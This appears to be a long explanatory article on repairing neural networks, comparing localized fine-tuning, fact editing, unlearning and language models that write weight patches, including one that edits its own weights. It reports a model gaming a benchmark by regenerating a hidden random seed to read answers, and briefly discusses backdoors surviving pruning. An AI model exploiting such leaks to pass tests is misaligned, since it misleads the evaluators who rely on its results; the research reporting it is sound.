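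Researchers have also found that networks can develop weaknesses similar to backdoors without an attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Pruning neurons that are rarely active on clean data is poorly suited to removing these weaknesses. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied Fine-Pruning to ordinary networks and then searched for patterns that acted as triggers. One type of pattern worked as well as it had before pruning, and another worked only slightly less well. A shortcut learned from clean data is likely to use neurons that are active on clean data, so Fine-Pruning would keep those neurons. Success against planted backdoors is therefore weak evidence that pruning could correct a network's ordinary mistakes.

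### The comparison with unused code

Fine-Pruning resembles deleting every function that a program's tests never run. The deletion cannot change the result of any existing test, just as removing a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image cannot change the network's answers on those images. Deleting the untested functions also removes any malicious code that an attacker has hidden in them.

Both kinds of deletion can also remove something useful but rare. A program may need an untested function to recover from a disk error. The face network had to recognize 1,283 people, so allowing its accuracy to fall by 4 percentage points would let it stop recognizing about 51 of them entirely. Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which would not reveal such a loss.

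The comparison is less exact when pruning also removes neurons that are not idle. A line of code either runs during a test or does not, and a programmer can read it before deleting it, whereas a neuron may be slightly active on thousands of images, and its purpose cannot be read from its weights. A suppressed backdoor that returns is more like a malicious function that stays in the file after a programmer removes the call to it. The program then behaves correctly, but one new line that calls the function can restore the fault.

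Liu and colleagues saw it as an advantage of networks that fine-tuning can automatically restore abilities damaged by pruning, whereas in 2018 only a human programmer could rewrite a deleted part of a program. Coding agents have since narrowed that difference, but they usually work from a description of what the code should do. Fine-tuning needs only clean examples, which is why it can leave a backdoor in place.

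## What is gained by fine-tuning only the parts held responsible?

Fine-Pruning deletes neurons in one layer and then retrains everything that remains. Other methods fine-tune only the parts that seem responsible for a failure and freeze the rest. In several tests on language models, this corrected the failure with less damage to other abilities than training every weight. The benefit may not come from finding the right parts, because training a random selection of the same size has sometimes worked as well.

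The procedure usually has four steps:

1. Run the network on failing examples and score each part, such as a layer or a weight matrix, for its role in the failure.
2. Select the parts with the highest scores and freeze the others.
3. Train the selected parts on the sum of two losses. One falls as the network corrects the failures, and the other rises as its behaviour on ordinary inputs changes.
4. Test the result on held-out inputs.

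Surgical fine-tuning, which trains one chosen group of layers, and last-layer retraining follow a similar plan with a simpler choice of where to train.

### How IRepair chooses what to train

*IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to language models that produce toxic text. It is a different method from I-REPAIR, mentioned earlier.

The idea comes from program slicing. A slice is the set of statements that could affect a particular value, so a programmer investigating a wrong total can ignore every line outside the slice for that total. A transformer consists of a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which passes information between words, and a feed-forward part. Every block affects the output, so a strict slice would contain the whole network. IRepair instead ranks the blocks by their sensitivity to toxic text:

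sensitivity of a block = √(sum of the squared gradients of its weights)

The gradients are those of the loss on toxic passages. A block with only two weights, with gradients of 3 and 4, would have a sensitivity of 5.

At each training step, IRepair takes a small batch of toxic passages, finds the most sensitive block and updates only that block, using this loss:

loss = α × loss on non-toxic versions of the passages + change in behaviour on ordinary text

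The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The ordinary text consists of about 15,000 passages that the model itself generated, minus the toxic ones. At the next step, IRepair ranks the blocks again and may choose a different one. Imtiaz and colleagues give three reasons for ranking them again: several blocks may contribute to the failure, repairing one may leave another as the most sensitive, and the block that contributes most may differ from batch to batch.

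The sensitivity score uses only failing cases, as localization did in the 2019 version of Arachne, so protecting other behaviour depends on the second term of the loss.

### Results on toxic text

Imtiaz and colleagues repaired GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, which have between 0.8 and 1.6 billion weights and are small by current standards. The repair set contained 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic passages. They then tested each repaired model on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic continuations, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

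They measured side effects by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word in a text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

The main comparison was with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the whole model to prefer the non-toxic passage in each pair. The table also includes whole-model fine-tuning with the same two losses as IRepair. The figures are averages over the three models, and lower is better in both columns.

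| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| DPO, all weights | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Same losses as IRepair, all weights | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| IRepair | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| IRepair without the KL term | 8.0 | 18.6 |

Imtiaz and colleagues describe IRepair as 43.6% more effective than DPO. This is the relative difference between IRepair's 88.7% reduction in toxicity and DPO's 61.8%. Perplexity rose by 11% with IRepair and 20.3% with DPO.

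These methods differed in learning rate as well as localization. IRepair's rate was 50 times that of DPO and ten times that of whole-model training with the same losses. Imtiaz and colleagues tuned the rates separately and argue that a localized repair can tolerate larger steps, which would be an advantage of localization. With the same losses as IRepair, whole-model training reduced GPT-2 XL's toxicity to 5.2, close to IRepair's 4.7, but left GPT-Neo's almost unchanged at 37.9. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of the average gap between the methods may be due to unsuccessful training runs.

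IRepair also took about twice as much GPU time as DPO on average, although it used less memory. It needs an extra pass through the network to choose the block, and it trained for more steps.

Perplexity is a broad measure of side effects. It would detect a general decline in the model's writing, but a model could lose particular facts or skills with little change in its average perplexity. The toxicity score is also an average, so neither figure gives a repair rate or a break rate.

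### Did the choice of block matter?

Imtiaz and colleagues tested two other ways of choosing the block. One trained the least sensitive block at each step. The other measured sensitivity once, before the repair, and trained the most sensitive block throughout. The table gives the toxicity after each repair, with the KL term included.

| Block trained | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
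| None | 41.5 | 48.2 | 40.9 |
| Most sensitive, chosen at each step | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Most sensitive, chosen once | 39.0 | 4.3 | 40.6 |
| Least sensitive, chosen at each step | 42.1 | 47.3 | 40.9 |

Choosing a block once was enough to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 XL, where the most sensitive block was about 28% more sensitive than the next. In the other two models, the difference was only 8% and 6.5%, and training one block barely reduced toxicity.

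These results do not show that sensitivity is a good way to choose which block to train. The least sensitive block is, by definition, the one where small changes to the weights affect the toxic text least, so it is a weak baseline. The fixed choice can also change only one block in total, while IRepair changes one block per step and possibly many by the end. Training a randomly chosen block at each step would have been a fairer comparison, but Imtiaz and colleagues did not test this.

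They also report that "error density", meaning average sensitivity, was 773% higher in the most sensitive fifth of the blocks than in the rest. But their figures for the three models are 245%, 121% and 1,138%, an average of about 501%. Error density shows where small changes most affect toxic text, which may not be where the toxicity originates.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Researchers can test localization more precisely with facts than with toxicity, because they can change one fact and check whether others stay the same. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for locating facts, and ROME, a method for changing them.

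Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher records its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the words "Space Needle" makes "Seattle" unlikely.
3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the researcher copies the clean activity back at one place in the network.

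If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.51 in the restored run, the tracing effect at that place is 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle layers as the model processed the last part of the subject's name. They proposed that middle feed-forward layers store facts, because the feed-forward layers had a stronger effect there than attention.

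ROME changes a fact by editing one matrix, W, in one of these layers. It treats the matrix as a memory that receives a vector k, representing the subject, and returns a vector v, representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds the k for "Space Needle" and searches for a v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then computes a new matrix:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

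Here C summarises the vectors that the layer receives on ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the difference between the desired output v and the current output Wk. The new matrix returns exactly v for the Space Needle and changes the outputs for other subjects as little as possible. On a standard test, 99.8% of the edits produced the new answer.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stored its facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and editing each fact at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at the layers where a fact has a large tracing effect.

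Edits were not more successful where tracing found larger effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five, and other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in these tests, yet adding the tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of it. The largest increases came when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's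 name, a task designed to resemble causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at other layers. Tracing may therefore correctly show where a fact passes through the network but not the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact.

Later work gives partial support. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that rephrasing a prompt about the Eiffel Tower moved the traced location of "Paris" from layer 16 to layer 12 or 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in hidden words. The correlation between a layer's tracing score and how well editing that layer worked was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. This test compared layers overall, whereas Hase and colleagues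 asked whether tracing could choose the layer for an individual fact. Tracing may find a generally good range of layers in some models without being able to choose the right one for a given fact.

### Targeting the place where the model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide but argue that a different kind of localization helps. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer, so it may favour components that turn a fact into an answer over those that retrieve the fact. A similar mistake in program repair would be to change the function that prints a customer's address and leave the wrong address in the database.

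To find where models retrieve facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activity at each layer. In Gemma-7B, the predictions improved rapidly between layers 2 and 7, which suggests these layers add the information. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward parts of such layers, using one loss to change the targeted facts and others to preserve the remaining facts and the model's behavior on ordinary text. They did the same with components chosen by causal tracing or at random, with the same number of trainable weights.

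One experiment trained models to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often they still gave basketball as the athlete's sport, first on the kind of prompt used in training and then on multiple-choice questions. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
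| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random selection | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After training the components chosen by causal tracing, the models usually stopped answering "basketball" to the original prompt but still chose it in multiple-choice questions, so the repair had overfitted to one way of asking. Training the fact-lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions much better. Its advantage over training all the weights was smaller, and both methods led models to choose basketball less often than the 25% expected from guessing among four sports.

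A harder task was to make the model associate individual athletes with a new, incorrect sport. After the fact-lookup repair, the model gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions more often than after the other methods, by more than 40 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half returned. Up to 63% of the other half returned after repairs guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup repairs. However, they call the results of training all weights or random components "competitive" with fact lookup. The relearning test is therefore better evidence against causal tracing than for fact-lookup localization.

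The random selection in the table hardly changed the answers to the original prompt, which suggests that its training was too weak. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for fact lookup, causal tracing and whole-model training, but they trained the random selection with the settings for causal tracing.

### The control that a claim of localization needs

A localized repair can outperform whole-model training simply because it changes fewer weights. To show that the choice of weights helped, researchers need a control that uses the same method on the same number of weights, chosen at random or from another layer. The control weights should be of the same types as the repaired ones, since attention and feed-forward weights may respond differently, and the control's learning rate needs separate tuning. Several random selections are better than one, because one alone may be unusually good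 or bad.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran this control on models trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. They first used three existing localization methods to select 10% of the value vectors, which are rows of the second matrix in the feed-forward layers. In both models tested, training a random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting the targeted facts and remembering others than training the selected 10%.

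To test whether the localization methods had chosen the wrong weights, Lee and colleagues controlled where the models stored the facts. They taught the models the facts to be forgotten by training only a chosen 10% of the value vectors, then tried to remove those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different 10%. Across four training methods, two models and five random seeds, they found no significant difference between the two repairs, so even knowing exactly where the facts were stored gave no measurable advantage.

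*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared training all of a model's weights with training only 800 components chosen for their role in a task, or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward parts. On arithmetic, both selections beat whole-model training, but the chosen components did no better than the random ones. *CLUE* (2025), by four of the same researchers, had reported that localized methods for removing knowledge preserved other abilities better than whole-model methods. Such a comparison isn't enough to credit localization, since random components also beat whole-model training in the later experiment.

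Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *LACUNA*. They trained models to store invented personal details in known weights, then tested three existing methods for removing the details. The method that targeted those weights best scored only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple method restricted to the correct weights removed the details effectively. After further training on other personal details, models treated with it also leaked fewer of the removed email addresses than models treated with the existing methods. For numerical details such as phone numbers, it was no more resistant to this retraining than the best existing method.

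The main comparison in *LACUNA* does not include a random selection of the same number of weights, so the benefit could have come partly from training fewer weights. Lee and colleagues included that control but did not test whether further training would bring the facts back. An experiment with both the control and the retraining test would show whether changing the weights that store a fact makes its removal more durable.

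### Why do the results disagree?

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as success. Editing any of many layers can change a model's answer to a particular prompt, so location has little effect on that measure. Location may matter more for whether the change carries over to a different kind of question, as it did for Guo and colleagues. Hase and colleagues tested paraphrases and also found that success was unrelated to tracing results, but their paraphrases still asked the model to complete a sentence, which is a smaller change than switching to multiple choice.

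The number of weights probably matters too. RepTran changed only a few hundred weights, and this repaired far more failures than changing the same number of random weights. Lee and colleagues trained 10% of the value vectors, and a random selection that large may include enough useful weights for almost any repair. The number of weights cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that their chosen components began to outperform random ones when more components were selected.

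Chen and colleagues attribute that result to changes during training in which components are important for a task. They saw these changes when they trained all the weights, especially in the attention parts. A selection made beforehand can therefore freeze components that would have become useful, and a larger selection leaves out fewer of them. When they instead trained the components that were important after a full training run, the results on arithmetic improved substantially. This supports IRepair's practice of choosing again at each step. However, finding components this way requires training the whole model first, which localization is supposed to avoid.

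The feed-forward parts changed less, and Chen and colleagues argue that localization should therefore work better for facts than for skills. Their results support this only weakly. For hazardous biological knowledge, the forgetting score was 0.736 with the chosen components and 0.716 with random ones. For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

Models may also differ in how closely the targeted knowledge is tied to their other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and training methods the same. With all three methods tested, models that represented the two kinds of knowledge more separately forgot the target with less damage to the rest. If a model uses the same weights for both kinds, even accurate localization cannot separate them.

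## Can a language model write a weight patch as it writes a code patch?

The methods described so far follow a fixed procedure to choose weights and compute their new values. By contrast, a language model that repairs code reads the program and a description of the problem, then writes whatever patch seems right. In weight-space programming, a general language model similarly reads a neural network's weights and a description of the wanted behaviour, then writes new weights without gradient training. This has worked reliably on small networks when the weights and the description determine the answer. It has been less reliable when success depends on data that the language model cannot see, although the newest models do much better.

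### The first two repairs

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term on 2 November 2026. In one of its tests, a trained network controlled a car in a physics game. The car had to back up before jumping over a strip, and the network never got it across. GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI, read the network's weights and changed 6,073 of the 171,664 in a single reply, without any tools. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reviews the published results and reports that the controller failed in all 256 episodes before the edit and succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes after it.

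That was one edit of one controller, but *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports similar results with another language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Single edits raised the success rate from 0% to 100% for a car that has to climb a hill, and from 0% to 85.6% for a lunar lander that had hovered instead of landing.

The second repair by Takehi and colleagues involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the length limit. This time Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model up to 50 times on batches of text. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the published logs to explain how it found the patch:

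1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. It ran the model on all eight and compared the average internal activity. The difference gave a direction, u, in which the activity moves when the model loops.
3. It changed columns of the feed-forward output matrices in two layers, using the formula below.
4. It tried different columns and sizes of change on practice problems and kept what worked best.

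new column = w − α(u·w)u

Here w is the old column, and u·w is how strongly it pushes the model towards looping. If u·w is 0.2, α = 1 reduces the push to 0, and α = 6 reverses it to −1. The final patch used α = 6 on 64 columns in each layer. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the patch covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the length limit fell to 33%. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had practiced only on mathematics problems. The patch helped on both tests because looping had spoiled answers on both. It reduced the looping but did not teach the model any mathematics. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, accuracy rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

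The result also varied between attempts. In a separate attempt with 25 runs, Astra raised MATH-500 accuracy only to 14.1%. Kundu's replication was steadier, reaching 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1% with 10, 25 and 50 runs. Maier points out that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the patch with easier ways to stop loops, such as changing how the model selects its next word.

### Repairs that follow from the weights alone

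Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested Astra more systematically in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Their benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks on small networks, covering ten kinds of operation, including repair. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and run a network at most 50 times. It could not train a network, or choose its answer by minimizing an error measured on a network's outputs.

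Astra passed 83% of all scored instances. Among the repairs, it passed 59 of 59 when the weights and the task description determined the answer, but only 25 of 79 when the test used real photographs it had not seen.

In 34 of the 59, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had overwritten four to nine neurons of a network whose output stays the same when its inputs are reordered in certain ways. Astra had the reorderings and the number of damaged neurons, but not the neurons' locations.

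*Example: a missing neuron*

Suppose a network has three inputs, and swapping any of them leaves its output unchanged. Its three neurons have equal biases and equal effects on the output, and these input weights:

| Neuron | Weights |
|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 3, 1 |
| C | 7, −2, 0 |

Neurons A and B have the same weights in different orders, and their group lacks a neuron with the weights 1, 1, 3. Neuron C fits no group, so it must be the damaged one, and giving it those weights repairs it. We can find this repair without running the network.

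In the other 25 repairs, Astra had to switch off an internal feature whenever an odd number of stated conditions held. It built a small logic circuit out of neurons, and the result was exact on every possible input.

### Partial repairs of a mislabelled classifier

All 79 repairs judged on photographs come from one problem in two versions. The problem starts with a classifier that recognizes 12 breeds of cats and dogs. Further training on mislabeled photographs then damaged its last two layers. The mislabeling affected groups of four similar-looking breeds, with three breeds in each group labeled as the fourth. One version has two such groups and the other has three. Astra received the damaged weights, the list of wrong labels and a description of the faulty training, but no photographs or copy of the healthy layers. In the version with two groups, a repair passed if accuracy came within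 8 percentage points of the healthy network's, with a statistical margin, both overall and on the breeds that had kept their labels.

In this version, Astra repaired five of ten networks after half a round of faulty training, four after one round, two after two rounds, and one each after four and eight rounds. It usually removed a uniform shift from each row of weights. That shift is most of the damage early in the faulty training, but the damage later spreads into the neurons before the output, and the same correction leaves much of it in place. Astra estimated the size of the correction from statistics of the weights, and its estimates were usually too low. In all 79 instances, it submitted the repaired network without running it first.

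Most of the failures were what Yu and colleagues call incomplete fixing. All 37 unsuccessful repairs of this version fell short on overall accuracy, but only two fell short on the breeds whose names were untouched. After eight rounds of faulty training and Astra's repair, accuracy on the six breeds that had lost their names was still 29.9 points below the healthy network's on average.

Running the repaired network might not have revealed the problem, because Astra could test it only on images Astra had made itself. In another WEBench task, Astra merged two classifiers and checked the result on 36 such images. The merged network agreed with the originals on all of them, but it had lost 13 points of accuracy on real photographs. The images had activated neurons that don't help classify photographs, so the test relied on the same mistaken assumption as the patch.

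Better repairs were possible with the same information. At least one of three programs that Astra had written for networks it repaired successfully could repair the network in 35 of the 50 cases, but a developer would not know which program to use.

The difference between 59 of 59 and 25 of 79 does not isolate the effect of unseen data, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani constructed the first group of networks with a program, whereas the second group learned their weights from photographs. The comparison also covers only a few kinds of task. But results across the whole benchmark show the same pattern, with Astra passing all 448 instances that the weights alone determined and 514 of the 742 that depended on unseen data.

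### Newer models and a second benchmark

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also tested newer and competing models on 30 instances from ten tasks, three of them repairs of mislabelled classifiers. The last column shows the number of passes among the 15 instances judged on unseen photographs.

| Model | All 30 instances | Unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 97% | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 of 15 |
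| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 of 15 |
| ChatGPT Sol 6.1 | 57% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 1 of 15 |

Only Astra 6.2 repaired any of the mislabelled classifiers. The table exaggerates its lead over the original Astra, because the instances were those on which the original had done worst. The original passed 59% of all scored instances of the same ten tasks. But Astra 6.2 solved 16 of the 17 instances that the original had failed, which means that much of the original's weakness was due to the model and not to missing information.

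Larger networks are harder to patch. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) contains 42 tasks, 13 of them repairs, on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. A patch's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, multiplied by a penalty for damage to other abilities. A patch that achieves 60% of the improvement and lowers performance on another test by 10% scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, before small deductions for the size of the edit and the computing used.

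On the repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57 but skipped four tasks about looping models. When the network to repair was itself a language model, no language model's patch came close to a gradient-trained one. The scores are lower bounds, since runs flagged for possible rule-breaking counted as zero until a person reviewed them. For half of the benchmark's tasks, the known solution relies on data or methods that the language models could not use.

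Five other tasks tested whether models could tell if a requested edit was possible. The failed attempt on Gemma suggests that a patch can unblock a skill the network already has but is unlikely to add one it never learned. Three Claude models did no better than guessing at telling these cases apart, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. A language model may therefore waste effort on a patch that cannot work.

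### A model that repaired a damaged copy of itself

In the work above, one model edits a different and usually much smaller network. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, a damaged copy of itself to repair. They had replaced eight neighbouring rows of one weight matrix with random noise about 200 times as large as the normal values, and the damaged copy solved no mathematics problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupted, and it could read the copy's weights but not its own.

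The model was allowed 20 runs of the copy and used 12. Nine of these were paired tests, in which the edited and unedited copies answered the same problems with the same random seeds. The model found the corrupted matrix and wrote new values into the damaged rows. The new values differed from the originals, but the copy worked again. The patched copy solved 33% of unseen mathematics problems, compared with 57% for the undamaged model on other problems from the same collection. On six sets of image questions, it regained 83% of the original accuracy, although the model had tested its patch only on written mathematics.

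The repair generalized so widely because one fault had disabled everything. Such a fault is also unusually easy to locate, since measuring the size of each row would probably reveal values 200 times too large. A natural mistake, such as confusing two breeds, leaves no comparable sign in the weights. Smaller versions of the model still failed at the task with the same tools. Those with 4 and 9 billion weights submitted patches that left the copy unable to solve anything, and the one with 2 billion made no edit.

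### Search or understanding?

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the objection that a successful edit may come from search rather than from understanding the network. A language model that can run a network many times could try changes until one helps, as GenProg did with code. Such a patch can be useful if it passes held-out tests, but a model that understood why the patch worked could also predict its effect on untested inputs.

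Astra repaired the car's network without trial and error, because it had no way to run the network. It also ran no network in 570 of its 1,218 passes on WEBench. These results do not prove that Astra understood the faulty part, because a language model can ignore the old controller and write a new one from its knowledge of the task. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) asked two language models to adapt a steering network with 253 weights to a tractor with slower steering. One edited the trained network. The other replaced it, which shows that it understood steering but not that it had diagnosed the fault.

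The Qwen patch involved both analysis and search. According to Barry, Astra found the looping direction in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours and 28 runs choosing the columns and the size of the change. Removing that direction from every column of the two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it to only 12.5%.

Barry then replaced the eight-hour search with a linear program, the kind of calculation used for provable repair. The program computes the smallest change that pushes looping text away from the looping direction while barely affecting productive text. In his tests, this patch changed about 16,000 weights and reached 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's patch of about 130,000 weights. When a simple repetition detector also supplied the looping direction, the score was 47.8%. Conventional software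 can therefore make this repair nearly as well without a language model, but only after someone has chosen the kind of edit and the layers to change, both of which Barry took from Astra's solution.

Astra seems better at working out the direction of a change than its size. In one WEBench task, it had to say whether edits to a classifier raised or lowered recognition of a given breed. It passed all 30 scored instances, although regularities in how the researchers generated the edits may explain some of those passes. In another, it had to judge, without running the proposed repairs, whether they brought a damaged classifier within 8 points of its healthy accuracy. It judged 85% of the repairs correctly when the true accuracies were at least 6 points from the threshold, but 54% when they could be as close as 3 points. Rejecting every repair would have scored 58%. Astra's corrections to the mislabelled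 classifiers fit the same pattern, because they were usually too small.

Several experiments could separate search from understanding more clearly:

- **Give a conventional search method the same number of runs.** With 25 simulated drives, both of Oksanen's language models wrote a working controller into a network whose weights were all zero, while an evolutionary search found none. Yet when Claude Fable had to repair the trained network without any simulated drives, it succeeded only occasionally. Knowledge of control theory narrowed the search, but feedback was still important.
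- **Ask for predictions before the first run.** The language model would state which inputs the patch will correct and which it will break, and researchers would compare this with the result.
- **Disguise the network.** Reordering the neurons and rescaling their weights in a compensating way leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a model that understands the network should find an equivalent patch.

Ahmed used a similar control to test how Claude Opus 5.5 reads weights. Given an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Claude recognized the dataset and found the split between vehicles and animals. When Ahmed reordered the labels, Claude still found the split but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the usual order. Ahmed did not test editing, so the result shows only that correct-looking explanations can come from familiarity with a dataset.

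A language model can also pass a task by finding a leak. In early versions of some WEBench tasks, Astra worked out the random seed that had produced a network's initial weights, regenerated those weights and read off the hidden answer. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these passes and rebuilt the tasks. Astra's passes then fell from four of five to none on one task, which was to identify a classifier's shuffled outputs.

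### What a code agent can read, run and test

The restrictions on weight repair differ greatly between experiments, and a code agent usually has more to work with than any of them allow.

| Repair | Reads | Runs before submitting | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent on SWE-bench | Problem report, code, comments, existing tests | The program, repeatedly | Existing tests and its own |
| Car controller | Weights and a description | Nothing | None |
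| Looping language model | Weights and its own example texts | Up to 50 batches | Practice problems with known answers |
| Mislabelled classifier | Weights and a history of the fault | Up to 50 runs | Only images it makes itself |

A code agent can learn what a function is for from its name and comments. Weights have no such labels unless the researchers add them. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that when Astra identified which game a network played, the prompt had labelled the inputs with terms such as "agent" and "moving objects". With those labels, a simple plot of the first layer shows where the player moves, which is enough to recognize some of the games.

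Repairing the looping model is the closest match to ordinary code repair, because Astra could try a patch, measure the result and revise it. The mislabelled classifier raised the oracle problem again. Astra could create new images but had no reliable way to know what the healthy network would have answered, like a programmer who can run a program but has no examples of correct output.

Researchers impose these limits to keep analysis separate from training, but a developer would have no reason to keep them. With a few hundred correctly labeled photographs, the developer could let the language model measure each patch's effect or have it fine-tune the damaged layers. A fair test of practical value would compare the language model with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same photographs and computing time for both. In Oksanen's tractor study, gradient descent produced a more accurate controller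 but needed far more simulated driving, so the language model may be most useful when running the system takes a lot of time or money.

Like weight patches, code agents' patches can pass the available tests and still be wrong, and an independent check helps with both. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues let the 27-billion-weight model edit its own undamaged weights and tested each proposed patch once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model could then submit the patch or withhold it. It submitted nothing in five of the first eight sessions, and the best patch from the other three raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

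## How does changing a weight differ from changing a line of code?

A programmer can write a patch that applies only to inputs meeting a stated condition. A weight usually contributes to the answers for many inputs, so changing it can both fix unseen failures and break correct answers. However, programs also contain values that many functions share, and some neurons are active for only a few inputs.

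### One failure and four patches

Suppose a classifier computes x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" when the result is positive. It should also answer "yes" whenever x₂ is below 5, but it has not learned this. It gets (2, 3) wrong because 2 − 3 = −1. The developer has seen only this failure.

One possible patch raises the weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.6. The score for (2, 3) becomes 1.6 × 2 − 3 = 0.2, so the answer is now "yes". The patch also corrects (4, 4.5), an unseen failure, by raising its score from −0.5 to 1.9. But it makes the answer for (5, 6) wrong by raising the score from −1 to 2, which changes a correct "no" to "yes".

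If the classifier were ordinary code, the developer could instead add a line that returns "yes" when the input is exactly (2, 3). This breaks nothing, but it leaves (4, 4.5) wrong. A line that returns "yes" whenever x₂ is below 5 would correct every failure.

A network can come close to that condition with one extra neuron. The neuron computes 5 − x₂ and replaces negative results with zero, so it is inactive when x₂ is 5 or more:

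new score = x₁ − x₂ + 100 × max(0, 5 − x₂)

The score for (4, 4.5) becomes 49.5, and the score for (5, 6) stays at −1. The only remaining mistakes are for some inputs where x₂ is between about 4.95 and 5.

The table compares the four patches. The rates assume that x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Patch | (2, 3) | (4, 4.5) | (5, 6) | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
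| Weight raised to 1.6 | Right | Right | Wrong | 37.5% | 16% |
| Code naming only (2, 3) | Right | Wrong | Right | 0% | 0% |
| Code condition, x₂ < 5 | Right | Right | Right | 100% | 0% |
| Extra neuron | Right | Right | Right | 99% | 0% |

The first patch would alter exactly the same answers if it were made in code, by changing 1.0 to 1.6 in the line `score = 1.0 * x1 - x2`. The last two patches limit the damage with a condition that separates the failing inputs from the rest.

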